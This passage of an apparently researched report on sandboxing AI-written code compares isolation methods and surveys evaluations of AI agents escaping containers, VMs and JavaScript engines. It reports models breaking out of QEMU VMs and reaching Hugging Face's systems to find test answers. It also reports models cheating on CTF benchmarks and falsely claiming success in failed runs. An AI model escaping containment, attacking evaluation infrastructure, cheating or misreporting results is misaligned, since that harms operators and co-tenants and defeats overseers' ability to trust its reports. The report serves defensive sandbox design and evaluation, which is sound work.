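| Language-level restriction | Checks by the interpreter or a library | Process, memory, permissions and kernel | A few functions in Monty; every object a script can reach in vm2 | Microseconds for Monty |
| Separate process and user | Separate memory maps and file permissions | Kernel, network and publicly readable files | About 350 system calls | Milliseconds, plus loading the interpreter |
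| seccomp | Kernel checks each call against a list | Kernel | From four calls to nearly all of them | Almost none, but a small cost on every call |
| Container | Namespaces, control groups and usually seccomp | Kernel | Often hundreds of calls, plus `/proc` and `/sys` | About 0.2 seconds in Pydantic's test |
| gVisor | A second kernel answers the script's calls | Part of the host's kernel | 237 calls to the Sentry, which can make at most 68 to the host | Similar to a container's, according to its developers |
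| Ordinary virtual machine | Guest kernel and simulated hardware | Hypervisor | Many simulated devices; 1.4 million lines in QEMU | Seconds |
| Firecracker microVM | The same, with very few devices | KVM | A handful of devices; 24 calls and 30 `ioctl` requests from Firecracker to the host | 0.1 to 0.15 seconds |

The counts date from 2019 and 2020, and the times were measured on different machines, so only large differences are meaningful. With every method in the table, the code also shares the host's processor unless the operator runs it on a separate machine.

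### Spectre

Sharing a processor became a serious problem in January 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors save time. When a program checks whether it may read something, the processor often guesses the result and continues without waiting for it. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the work, and the program never receives the data. But the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A program can infer what the discarded work accessed by measuring how long later reads take.

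A script on a web page could therefore learn secrets from elsewhere in its process without a reference to them and without any bug in the JavaScript engine. The reachability diagram has no arrow for this, and a proof like ADsafe's doesn't cover it. Browser makers first reduced the precision of the clocks that scripts could read and withdrew a feature that scripts could use to build a better clock. These changes slowed attacks but didn't prevent them. V8's developers eventually concluded that changes inside the engine could not reliably keep secrets from code in the same process, including code in another V8 isolate. Chrome began putting different sites in separate processes by default on desktop computers in 2018, and Firefox followed in 2021.

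Moving secrets to another process helps because the script's memory map no longer includes them and the kernel can apply defences when it switches between processes. However, gVisor's developers acknowledge that their sandbox doesn't stop Spectre-style attacks, which the host's kernel or the hardware has to prevent. Virtual machines have also been vulnerable to processor flaws such as L1TF, which is mentioned in gVisor's security model and could let a program in one virtual machine attack another that was sharing its processor core. AWS publishes recommendations on such attacks for people who run Firecracker. An operator who keeps a secret on a different physical machine doesn't have to worry about these attacks.

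### A model against two kinds of virtual machine

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2026, describes a test of GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. The author, who had early access to the model, told it to break out of a QEMU virtual machine on a Linux computer and read a file on the host. The agent could do anything inside the virtual machine and worked for hours with little help.

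The author counts three escapes, but the first attempt locked up the host before it finished, so two is a safer count. The author had no doubt that the model would have succeeded with more work. After each attempt the author updated the software, and the model got out again. For the last attempt, the virtual machine ran the newest version of QEMU, with unneeded features removed, on a kernel from an older Debian release.

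The model also attacked Firecracker. It did not escape, but it locked up the host through flaws that Linux developers had already fixed in newer kernels. The author thinks the model might have escaped with more time but calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target".

This was one person's test on one computer. The agent program ran on the host and accessed the virtual machine from there, which left room for cheating, although the author could inspect the finished attacks. Even so, one successful escape is enough to show that the model can defeat an ordinary virtual machine. The Firecracker result is weaker evidence, because a failure to escape in a limited time doesn't show that escape is impossible. Locking up the host also does real harm, since every customer on that machine loses service.

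Most of the author's advice aims to reduce what a model can attack and how long it has to do so. The author recommends virtualization software designed with a small attack surface, such as Firecracker, and a version of Linux that gets fixes quickly. Stable editions like Debian's copy fixes back into older software, which the author now considers too slow. The author also advises operators to withhold network access, credentials and features that the task doesn't need, keep logs, watch the agent while it works, limit its time, and give it a fresh environment for each use.

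### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A defender of vm2 could use this test to argue that both kinds of boundary fail, because kernels and hypervisors, like interpreters, have bugs that their developers fix one at a time. On this view, moving from a language-level restriction to a virtual machine only lengthens the time between escapes.

The argument is strongest on the size of the interface. A script in Monty can use only a small language and whatever functions the host adds, which is arguably less than the hundreds of system calls open to a script in a container. Monty might be harder to escape from than a carelessly configured container. But this argument doesn't extend to vm2, smolagents or any other tool that restricts a large language from inside, because nobody can list all the operations that a script in full JavaScript can combine. A system call filter, by contrast, is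 a finite list of allowed calls, and new calls stay forbidden until someone adds them.

Responsibility for fixing escapes also differs. Linux developers and hypervisor maintainers regard it as a bug if a process can take over the machine, but Python's developers, according to their security model, leave escapes for the sandbox's maintainers to fix.

Independence between layers matters more than the strength of any one layer. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking each of two layers. If the layers fail independently, the chance of breaking both is 1 in 100. If they share code and half of the attacks that break the first also break the second, the chance is 1 in 20. Adding seccomp to a container helps less than it might seem to because the same kernel enforces both, so an attacker who takes over that kernel has defeated both. gVisor's Sentry and the host's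 kernel are separate programs written in different languages, so a single mistake is unlikely to break both. Firecracker falls between these two cases. The jailer and seccomp confine an attacker who takes over the Firecracker process, but a bug in KVM is a bug in the host's kernel, which enforces all of those restrictions.

By this reasoning, a language-level restriction can be a useful layer. Monty shares no code with the Linux kernel, so an attacker who has to escape from Monty and then from a microVM must solve two quite different problems. For calculations that Monty supports, the extra layer adds very little overhead.

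Language-level restrictions differ most from isolation by the operating system or a virtual machine in what a single failure exposes, as n8n's side container showed. A script that escapes from vm2 immediately has the host's memory and permissions, while one that takes over Python inside a microVM gains nothing new. With this kind of isolation, an operator can ensure that the first failure, and perhaps the second, exposes nothing valuable. That isn't possible with a restriction that shares the host's memory. No boundary is certain to hold, as the defender of vm2 argues, which is a reason to use several.

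### The spreadsheet assistant in layers

The web server in the spreadsheet example ran the model's script beside the database password. A safer arrangement puts the script on another machine, called a worker here, which holds no secrets:

```
web server: password, provider key, all spreadsheets
   │
   │   script and one spreadsheet out; plain text back
   │
worker machine: host kernel, no secrets
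   └── Firecracker process: few system calls allowed
         └── guest kernel: no network device
               └── Python: the script and one spreadsheet
```

The worker starts a new microVM for each customer's session and gives it the spreadsheet as a file on a simulated disk. Inside, the script runs under an account without administrator rights, in ordinary Python with the library that supplies `groupby`. The script cannot reach any file, environment variable or memory that contains the database password or the model provider's key. The worker limits the script's memory and time from outside and destroys the microVM when the session ends.

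Suppose a supplier's hidden instructions produce a hostile script. It doesn't need to escape from Python, because nobody has restricted Python. It can read the spreadsheet, as it was meant to, but it can't send the contents to the supplier because it has no network. If it exploits the guest kernel, it controls a simulated computer that contains the same spreadsheet. If it then breaks out through a simulated device, it is confined to a process that can use only 24 different system calls. It controls the worker only if it also escapes from that process, or if it escapes through KVM. On the worker, it may find the spreadsheets of other customers whose sessions are running. The password is still on a different machine, but the script can now attack the worker's connection to the web server. The web server should therefore accept nothing from the worker except answers, and the company's firewall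 should stop the worker from contacting the database or anything else.

Some tasks need a network, for example to look up exchange rates. The operator can then permit connections to only one service, but that service becomes part of the attack surface, and a script that can send it requests may be able to hide data in them. gVisor's developers write that "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture". An attacker who can reach a vulnerable service doesn't have to escape the sandbox. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models in a test sandbox, whose network access was limited to installing software packages, had reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. For exchange rates, the web server could avoid the risk by fetching them beforehand and adding them to the spreadsheet.

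Because the answer comes from untrusted code, the web server should limit its length, accept only plain text, and never load it as a Python object. The remote executors in smolagents could once load output that way, using pickle. Displaying the answer as plain text also prevents it from making the customer's browser fetch something from the supplier's site, but no layer can verify whether the answer is true.

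This setup adds perhaps 150 milliseconds for the microVM and somewhat more for loading Python's libraries, while the model may already have taken several seconds to write the script. The operator can hide the delay by keeping a few microVMs started and unused, as Pydantic does with Monty's workers. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a similar setup in SandboxEscapeBench, which runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine so that a model that escapes the container is still confined.

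## What CTF-style evaluations of AI agents have found

The Trail of Bits test was too small to show how often models escape or how they compare. Researchers measure this with evaluations modelled on capture the flag (CTF), a security exercise in which competitors prove success by retrieving a secret string, the flag. The format suits AI agents because a program can mark an attempt by comparing two strings, without relying on the model's report. In SandboxEscapeBench, the container test from the UK's AI Security Institute, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly reported success in 87% of the failed runs that the researchers checked.

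### How an evaluation works

The researchers hide the flag where a model should be able to reach it only by exploiting a weakness. In SandboxEscapeBench, the flag is in a file on the host, and the model has two tools, one for running commands and one for submitting an answer. The evaluation software runs each command in the container and returns the output before the model chooses the next. A run ends when the model submits the right string or uses up its budget, which SandboxEscapeBench sets in tokens. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) limits the number of turns instead, because a limit on cost or time would penalise models whose providers charge more or respond more slowly.

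A model may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so researchers run each task several times from a clean start. They can then report the share of runs that succeeded or the share of tasks that the model solved at least once. The second figure is usually higher. If a model has a chance p of succeeding in one run, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k runs is

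1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The 83% figure is more relevant if an attacker can retry unnoticed, and the 30% figure if one failed attempt would raise an alarm. Five runs are also a small sample. By the method Marchand and colleagues use to calculate uncertainty, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%.

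An escape test also needs an outer sandbox in case the model succeeds. In SandboxEscapeBench, a virtual machine around each container fills this role and is also the "host" that holds the flag. Models do sometimes attack the systems around a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking an evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI later simulated that evaluation's hardest tasks with decoy targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never tried.

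### What a captured flag shows

A captured flag shows only that the model obtained the string. *Cybench* (2024) is a widely used set of 40 tasks from professional-level competitions. When it came out, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks in a single unguided attempt. No model working that way solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. By early 2026, Anthropic described Cybench as saturated, because Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task.

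Some passing scores on Cybench come from cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web search and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, then audited every run. They counted it as cheating if a model looked up a published solution or searched the test's files for the flag. When the models weren't told not to cheat, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks and cheated on eight of them.

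A stern warning reduced the share of tasks on which models tried to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. The number of honest solutions rose from 132 to 174, so models had apparently been cheating on some tasks they could solve honestly. Even with the warning, eight models passed at least one task by cheating.

SandboxEscapeBench had a similar problem. During development, models found four routes to the flag that bypassed the intended weakness, all of which were then closed. Such shortcuts spoil a benchmark's measurements, and for an operator they are still escapes. They also show that even security specialists can leave gaps in a purpose-built sandbox.

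A legitimate success is also limited evidence about what would happen in ordinary use. The SandboxEscapeBench prompt tells the model to escape and that it has permission, so the score doesn't measure whether a model would try to escape while summarising a spreadsheet. No defenders are present to notice a clumsy attempt. The model also starts with the information that a weakness exists, which removes one reason to give up.

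Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model may be unwilling or may stop early. In SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, well below the older GPT-5's rate. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But they also found language resembling a refusal in about 46% of its runs, and in 92% of the failures they examined, it stopped before its budget ran out. Its score therefore partly reflects reluctance, which an attacker might be able to overcome.

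### SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers deliberately included. Four concern orchestration software, such as Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the runtime, which starts each container and applies the operator's settings, and six concern the kernel.

Some of the weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container far more access than it needs. Others are bugs in old versions of the software that its developers have since fixed.

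A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need. The easiest should take less than ten minutes, and the hardest should take one to two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks independently and usually agreed to within one level.

In the original experiment, nine models attempted each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, each succeeding in about half of its runs. Both solved the tasks at the two easiest levels in every scored run, though a few Opus runs have no score. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its runs and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

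The table gives the share of scored runs that succeeded, including later results for newer models with a much larger budget.

| Model | Tokens per run | Level 1 (3 tasks) | Level 2 (3 tasks) | Level 3 (7 tasks) | Level 4 (2 tasks) | Level 5 (3 tasks) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
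| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Marchand and colleagues give three overall success rates for Opus 4.5. It succeeded in 44 of 90 planned runs, or 49%. The 52% in the table leaves out six runs that have no score. The paper describes the third figure, 56%, as a share of runs, but it matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, 10 out of 18.

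The paper's text also reports no successes at levels 4 and 5 in the original experiment. That is true of GPT-5, but the detailed results show that Opus 4.5 succeeded in two of 14 runs at level 5. Both were on a task for which the researchers had caught Opus 4.5 using a shortcut. They may have left them out of the text for that reason, but they don't say so.

#### Budgets and hints

Many runs cost about $1, so an attacker can afford to try often. Across all the tasks, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Individual tasks didn't always follow this pattern. In some, nearly all the successful runs took a similar amount of work, so one longer run would help more than several short ones. In others, successful runs ranged from short to very long, so repeated tries would be a better use of the same money. A model's failure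 with a small budget is therefore poor evidence that a container is secure.

In another version of the test, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the weakness was. The hint helped both models a great deal when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens, so difficulty finding the weakness seems to have held them back early on. With larger token budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Hiding the details of a sandbox may therefore delay some models without stopping them.

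#### The update with newer models

Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models and raised the token limit to 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026 but not released to the public, solved every task at least once and succeeded in 76 of 90 runs.

In the other 14, it crashed its own sandbox while attempting an exploit and could no longer run commands. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the attack. That is reasonable for measuring escapes, but some of the crashes in the extended runs took down the whole virtual machine, which in real use would be an outage.

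The paper compares Opus 4.5's 56% with Mythos Preview's 100% to show how quickly the benchmark became too easy. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because Mythos Preview had 40 times as many tokens. But the extra tokens alone are unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's score, since Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the same 100 million tokens and none solved a level 4 task.

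Level 4 was also the hardest level for Mythos Preview, which did much better at level 5. Level 4 had only two tasks, so this may be an accident of which tasks the researchers chose. The result also suggests that the time a human expert needs for a task only roughly predicts how hard it is for a model.

AISI reports that every successful breakout in the original experiment used a previously disclosed flaw, so these results don't show that models can escape from any container. Operators can prevent the configuration mistakes by setting up containers carefully, and fix the old bugs by installing updates. But the easiest tasks involve mistakes like those developers make when they build an agent in a hurry, and the leading models exploited those almost every time.

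SandboxEscapeBench also leaves out flaws in the applications that run inside a container. An escape from vm2 or the smolagents executor would probably count as one of these flaws, so the benchmark provides little evidence about language-level restrictions.

### JavaScript engines

Tests on JavaScript engines are more relevant to language-level restrictions, because a memory-safety bug in the engine can defeat both vm2's wrappers and V8 isolates.

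*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports such a test on Firefox's engine. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in version 147 of the browser, all of which Mozilla fixed in version 148. When the researchers asked it to write exploits for them, it produced a working one only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control of the program another 29 times. The 181 are successful attempts, not different bugs, and the post doesn't give the exact number of attempts, so the precise success rate is unknown.

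According to a footnote, the target was a test program that imitated a Firefox content process but lacked the browser's process sandbox and other additional defences. An exploit in this test would give an attacker control of a process that, in a real browser, would have few permissions. The missing protections make less difference to somebody running scripts in the same process as a web server, because that process has no comparable sandbox unless the operator adds one.

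Lee and Brumley tested nine models on V8 with its normal protections switched on, including the heap sandbox, which is meant to keep a memory bug from affecting anything outside the JavaScript heap. They gave each model 41 known bugs, one at a time, along with the developers' fix for each. Each model had three runs of 300 turns on each bug, and they recorded how far it got in its best run. The table covers four of the models and shows the number of bugs on which each one reached each stage.

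| Model | Triggered the bug | Gained some control inside the heap sandbox | Got past the heap sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |

None of the eight publicly available models ran its own code in this main version of the test. GPT-5.5 did so on one bug when it used OpenAI's coding program instead of the researchers' simpler one. Counting any crash as a success would have made the public models look much closer to Mythos Preview than they were. The heap sandbox seems to have been an obstacle for them, since several gained some control inside it but got no further.

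That obstacle did not last long. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have learned about the benchmark's bugs in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. While working on it, Astra also found and used two bugs that V8's developers didn't know about. These scores come from a version with special access for security work, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance.

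The browser defences missing from the Firefox test might not have stopped these models. In a separate assessment led by security experts, Astra escaped from a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also wrote a browser exploit that got past both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. These are individual successes and don't give a success rate.

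Most of the bugs in these tests were already public and patched, so a host that updates its engine promptly would not have them. The two new bugs Astra found are more worrying than its perfect score on the known ones, because operators can't patch a bug that nobody has reported.

### Escapes from restricted interpreters

CTF competitions often include "jail" tasks, in which the player must escape a restricted interpreter. These tasks most closely resemble sandboxes such as pysandbox and RestrictedPython, but the main AI benchmarks don't report them separately.

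Cybench puts its jail tasks in its "miscellaneous" category, alongside unrelated puzzles. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines several existing test sets, labels Cybench's tasks by the skills they need. At least three involve exploiting Python. One of those, "just another pickle jail", is labeled "sandbox escape" and involves restrictions on loading Python's pickle format. No model solved Cybench's pickle tasks in 2024.

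Kouremetis and colleagues included the same task in their audit. Across all models and prompts, only 3 of 65 runs (about 5%) solved it without cheating, compared with about 32% for all 23 tasks together. This is the most direct published result on a language-level restriction, and it suggests that such escapes were still difficult for most leading models in mid-2026.

But it is one task, and it concerns loading stored objects, which is narrower than running a whole script. Each run lasted at most 30 minutes, and the 22 models didn't include Mythos Preview or Astra. CTF puzzle designers also try to close every route except a difficult one. vm2's developers tried to close every route, but people reported dozens of escapes they had missed. A low score on a well-made puzzle may therefore make real sandboxes look safer than they are. On the other hand, a player knows that a puzzle has a solution,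 while someone attacking a small interpreter such as Monty doesn't know whether an escape exists once its developers have fixed the known bugs.

NYU CTF Bench, which uses tasks from a university-level competition, also mixes different kinds of task within a category. It lists one task with a restricted Python interpreter under "pwn", the usual CTF name for taking control of a program. Pwn tasks typically involve memory bugs, so an agent could score well in the category without solving this one. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) uses the task as a case study of an automated judge, and describes the agent's work as closely matching an expert's solution. The sandbox relied on a denylist, so the result fits the history of pysandbox, but one example isn't enough to establish how often models succeed.

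*CyberSecEval 2* (2024) addresses language-level escapes more directly, with some prompts that ask a model to write code that breaks out of a Python interpreter. These prompts test whether the model agrees to help with an attack. The results are a poor measure of how often escapes would succeed, because a model can agree and still write code that doesn't work.

None of these evaluations gives a success rate for vm2, RestrictedPython, smolagents or a similar tool, so there is little direct evidence on how well AI agents escape from restricted interpreters. A useful test would run several models, each with the same budget, against several of these sandboxes, using both versions with known flaws and versions where those flaws have been fixed. It would report results separately for each sandbox. It would also separate logic escapes from memory-safety escapes, because skill at one may not carry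 over to the other. Exploiting a memory bug in V8 takes detailed knowledge of the engine's memory layout, while a logic escape may take only a thorough search through permitted operations.

Nobody has published such a test, so the rest of the evidence is indirect. The container results show that leading models can explore an unfamiliar environment and exploit a known weakness in it, and the engine results show that the best of them can attack the code beneath a language-level restriction. The most recent measure of their general ability is in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reported on 1 December that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that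 the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Some tasks are still too hard for GPT-6 Astra, which solved 39% of the "hard" challenges on real software and hardware in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and none at the highest level, "elite".

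## Do models find escapes more readily than human attackers?

Human attackers broke pysandbox twice in less than a day during its last challenge. Nobody has published a test of people and models on the same restricted interpreter, so a comparison has to draw on evidence from competitions, containers and browser engines.

"More readily" can also mean several things. A model might succeed in a larger share of its attempts than a person would, succeed sooner, or cost less. It might find kinds of escape that nobody has described, or make many more attempts.

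### Why a model should have the advantage

A model's training data probably includes much of what people have written about breaking sandboxes. The source code of CPython, V8 and Lua is public, and so are the advisories, mailing-list challenges and competition solutions that describe earlier escapes. Few people have read all of this, though anyone could. Models sometimes recall such material. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, its output referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases.

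Attempts are also cheap, at about a dollar for many runs in SandboxEscapeBench, and an attacker can run many at once.

Sandbox escapes should also be easy to check, since a script has either read the secret or it hasn't. A model can therefore discard failed attempts without human help, although it may not be able to tell how close they came. Other kinds of logic bug can be harder to verify. Carlini and colleagues found this to be so because the program never does anything obviously forbidden. They mostly looked for memory-safety bugs instead, partly because a testing tool can confirm those automatically.

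Finally, a model whose code is already running has access from the start and may see the error messages, whereas an outsider must first get a script to run and may never see the result. This advantage is smaller when the sandbox is publicly available, because anyone can install vm2 or RestrictedPython on a laptop and experiment in private.

Most of this argument is about how many attempts a model can make and what they cost. It gives little reason to think that a single attempt by a model is better than one by a skilled person.

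### How much repeated attempts help

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of escaping in one attempt. If its attempts are independent, its chance of escaping at least once in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92,

or about 92%. At a dollar per attempt, that would cost $50.

Real attempts aren't independent, because copies of the same model have the same training and tend to start with the same ideas. The 5% may also be an average over very different sandboxes. Suppose the model can never break half of all sandboxes and has a 10% chance per attempt against the others. Its average is still 5%, but 50 attempts against a sandbox picked at random produce an escape only about half the time. If it always breaks one sandbox in 20 and never breaks the rest, 50 attempts are no more likely to produce an escape than one.

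SandboxEscapeBench shows this effect. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of its runs. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have solved about 17 of the 18 tasks at least once in five runs each. It solved 10, because its successes were concentrated on the easier tasks. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in a 2025 contest between technology companies, where Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, but solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

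An attacker can vary their attempts. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of Mythos Preview to focus on a different file, so that they wouldn't find the same bug hundreds of times. Even so, several thousand scans of the Linux kernel produced no working attack over a network. The model found bugs that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting them. Monty's first contest drew almost 1.5 million requests, and Pydantic reported one real escape.

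Failed attempts can also reveal an attacker. Marchand and colleagues found that when models crashed their own sandboxes, the crash typically came about a tenth of the way through the run. An operator who notices the first crash may prevent the other 49 attempts.

### People and models in the same competitions

CTF competitions offer the most direct comparisons, because people and models attempt the same tasks. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports on two competitions in March 2025 that AI agents could enter. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes entering GPT-5 in three live events later that year, by pasting the tasks into ChatGPT or using OpenAI's coding program. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers NeuroGrid, a contest between human-only teams and teams that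 used AI agents under human supervision. A Korean news report, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026), gives the result of an AI entrant in the finals of Codegate, an international competition held in Seoul.

| Competition | Field | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | 403 registered teams | 20th, with 19 of 20 tasks solved |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | 8,129 registered human teams | 859th, with 20 of 62 tasks solved |
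| ASIS qualifier, 2025 | 368 teams that solved at least one task | 25th |
| NeuroGrid, November 2025 | 958 human-only and 120 AI-agent teams | 32 of 36 tasks solved; the best human team solved all 36 |
| Codegate finals, July 2026 | 3,333 people from 88 countries entered the competition | 18th in the general division |

The models beat most human teams but not the best ones. In NeuroGrid, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams across the whole field, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. There were three tasks that no AI team solved. The gap across the whole field may partly reflect who entered, since teams chose their own category and many of the human-only teams may have been beginners.

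The type of task also made a large difference. AI vs. Humans consisted of puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), which an agent could solve without contacting another computer. About two-thirds of the tasks in Cyber Apocalypse required contact with other computers, and the agents did much worse.

A more recent comparison is more favourable to models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a test of 12 combinations of model and agent software on new tasks from a live contest. The best combination ranked second among the top ten human teams and cost $96.32. Advanced agents needed about a fifth of the total running time. Some tasks that people found hard were easy for the agents, and vice versa, so a sandbox that has resisted human attackers may have flaws that a model would find quickly.

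By 2026, it had become difficult to find a purely human team for comparison. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 finishers in a large 2026 competition had registered AI agents. An AI entrant that finishes 18th in such a field has lost to people who also used AI. A former member of a leading international team argues in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that scoreboards no longer cleanly measure human skill. The Codegate report attributes victory largely to how teams combined several AI models.

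### Speed

Reworr and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved one cryptography task in 35 minutes, while the median time for human teams was 5 hours 52 minutes. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the human times were measured from when the organisers published the task and so include time teams spent on other tasks or asleep. The fastest human team took 25 minutes.

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that CAI, an AI agent that also competed in AI vs. Humans, was faster than people in some categories and slower in others. CAI took a total of 9 minutes to finish a set of reverse-engineering tasks, while people took 4.8 days. People were faster at cryptography and at pwn tasks, the category closest to attacks on an interpreter's C code. These figures come from older models. In NeuroGrid, the best AI teams worked three to four times as fast as the best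 human-only teams, which is more believable than the several-hundredfold difference in reverse engineering.

Researchers can also time people on each task in a benchmark and find the task length at which models start to fail. Petrov and Volkov calculated that in March 2025, AI agents had an even chance of solving a task that took a median competitor about an hour. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter threshold of 80% reliability, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then went well beyond the trend, completing the six longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt.

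AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, with few timings for the six longest. In SandboxEscapeBench, all the human times are estimates. A task's human time also doesn't show how quickly the model finished it. But professional penetration testers told Carlini and colleagues that they would have needed weeks to write some of the exploits that Mythos Preview had written in hours.

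### Cost

Carlini and colleagues report the clearest costs. They ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The search found a 27-year-old bug that could crash any machine running the system, along with several dozen other problems. The run that found the old bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the fair figure is the cost of the whole search. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000. Turning known Linux flaws into one complex working exploit took less than a day and cost less than $2,000.

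At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, two days of a specialist's work would cost more than $2,000. If the testers' estimate of weeks applies to that exploit, the model was much cheaper. However, Anthropic's figures don't appear to include the salaries of the people who set up the searches and checked the results.

*AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) disputes that models are cheaper than human experts. It discusses an AISI test in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task AISI estimated would take an expert 14 hours. In a passage reproduced by Bubbles, the blogger calculates that an expert would have been cheaper, faster and more reliable than Mythos Preview at April 2026 prices. The point about reliability was reasonable at the time, but AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.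 The 14-hour estimate is also uncertain, since The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's estimate for the same test as about 20 hours.

None of these prices is for escaping a language-level restriction. RestrictedPython has far less code than OpenBSD, so searching it thoroughly should cost less, though there may be no escape to find.

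### The Ladybird experiment

Competitions and benchmarks mostly test familiar kinds of target. In *RCE in Ladybird*, Dang and Duong (2026), of the security company Calif, tested a model against an engine that, as far as they knew, nobody had published an attack on. Ladybird is a new browser with its own JavaScript engine, and its developers are writing it without code from other browsers. Dang gave Claude the source code. Within a few hours, Claude had found a memory-safety bug and written an exploit that ran a program on the computer.

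Dang and Duong conclude that a model needs to have learned about attacks on similar software, but not necessarily on the particular target. JavaScript engines must follow the same standard and run fast, so their designers arrive at similar structures, and knowledge of one engine applies to others. They also attribute the speed of the attack to Ladybird's lack of the several layers of defence that would have stopped it in Chrome and Safari. A comparable result against Chrome would take a specialist team months.

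After publishing, they learned that a researcher known as tsune had found and reported the same bug a few days earlier. Ladybird's developers had already released a fix, but it was incomplete, and Claude's attack used the part the fix had missed.

The experiment shows that a model doesn't need a published attack on its target, but not that models invent new kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that most human attackers don't either, since they reuse known classes of flaw. Such reuse still threatens language-level restrictions, because many of vm2's escapes were new examples of a known class. In their February 2026 account of Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe how the model read the history of one program's repairs, then looked for places where its developers had left the same mistake uncorrected. That method seems well suited to a library with vm2's record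 of incomplete repairs, although nobody has published a controlled trial.

### Memory, planted flaws and expert help

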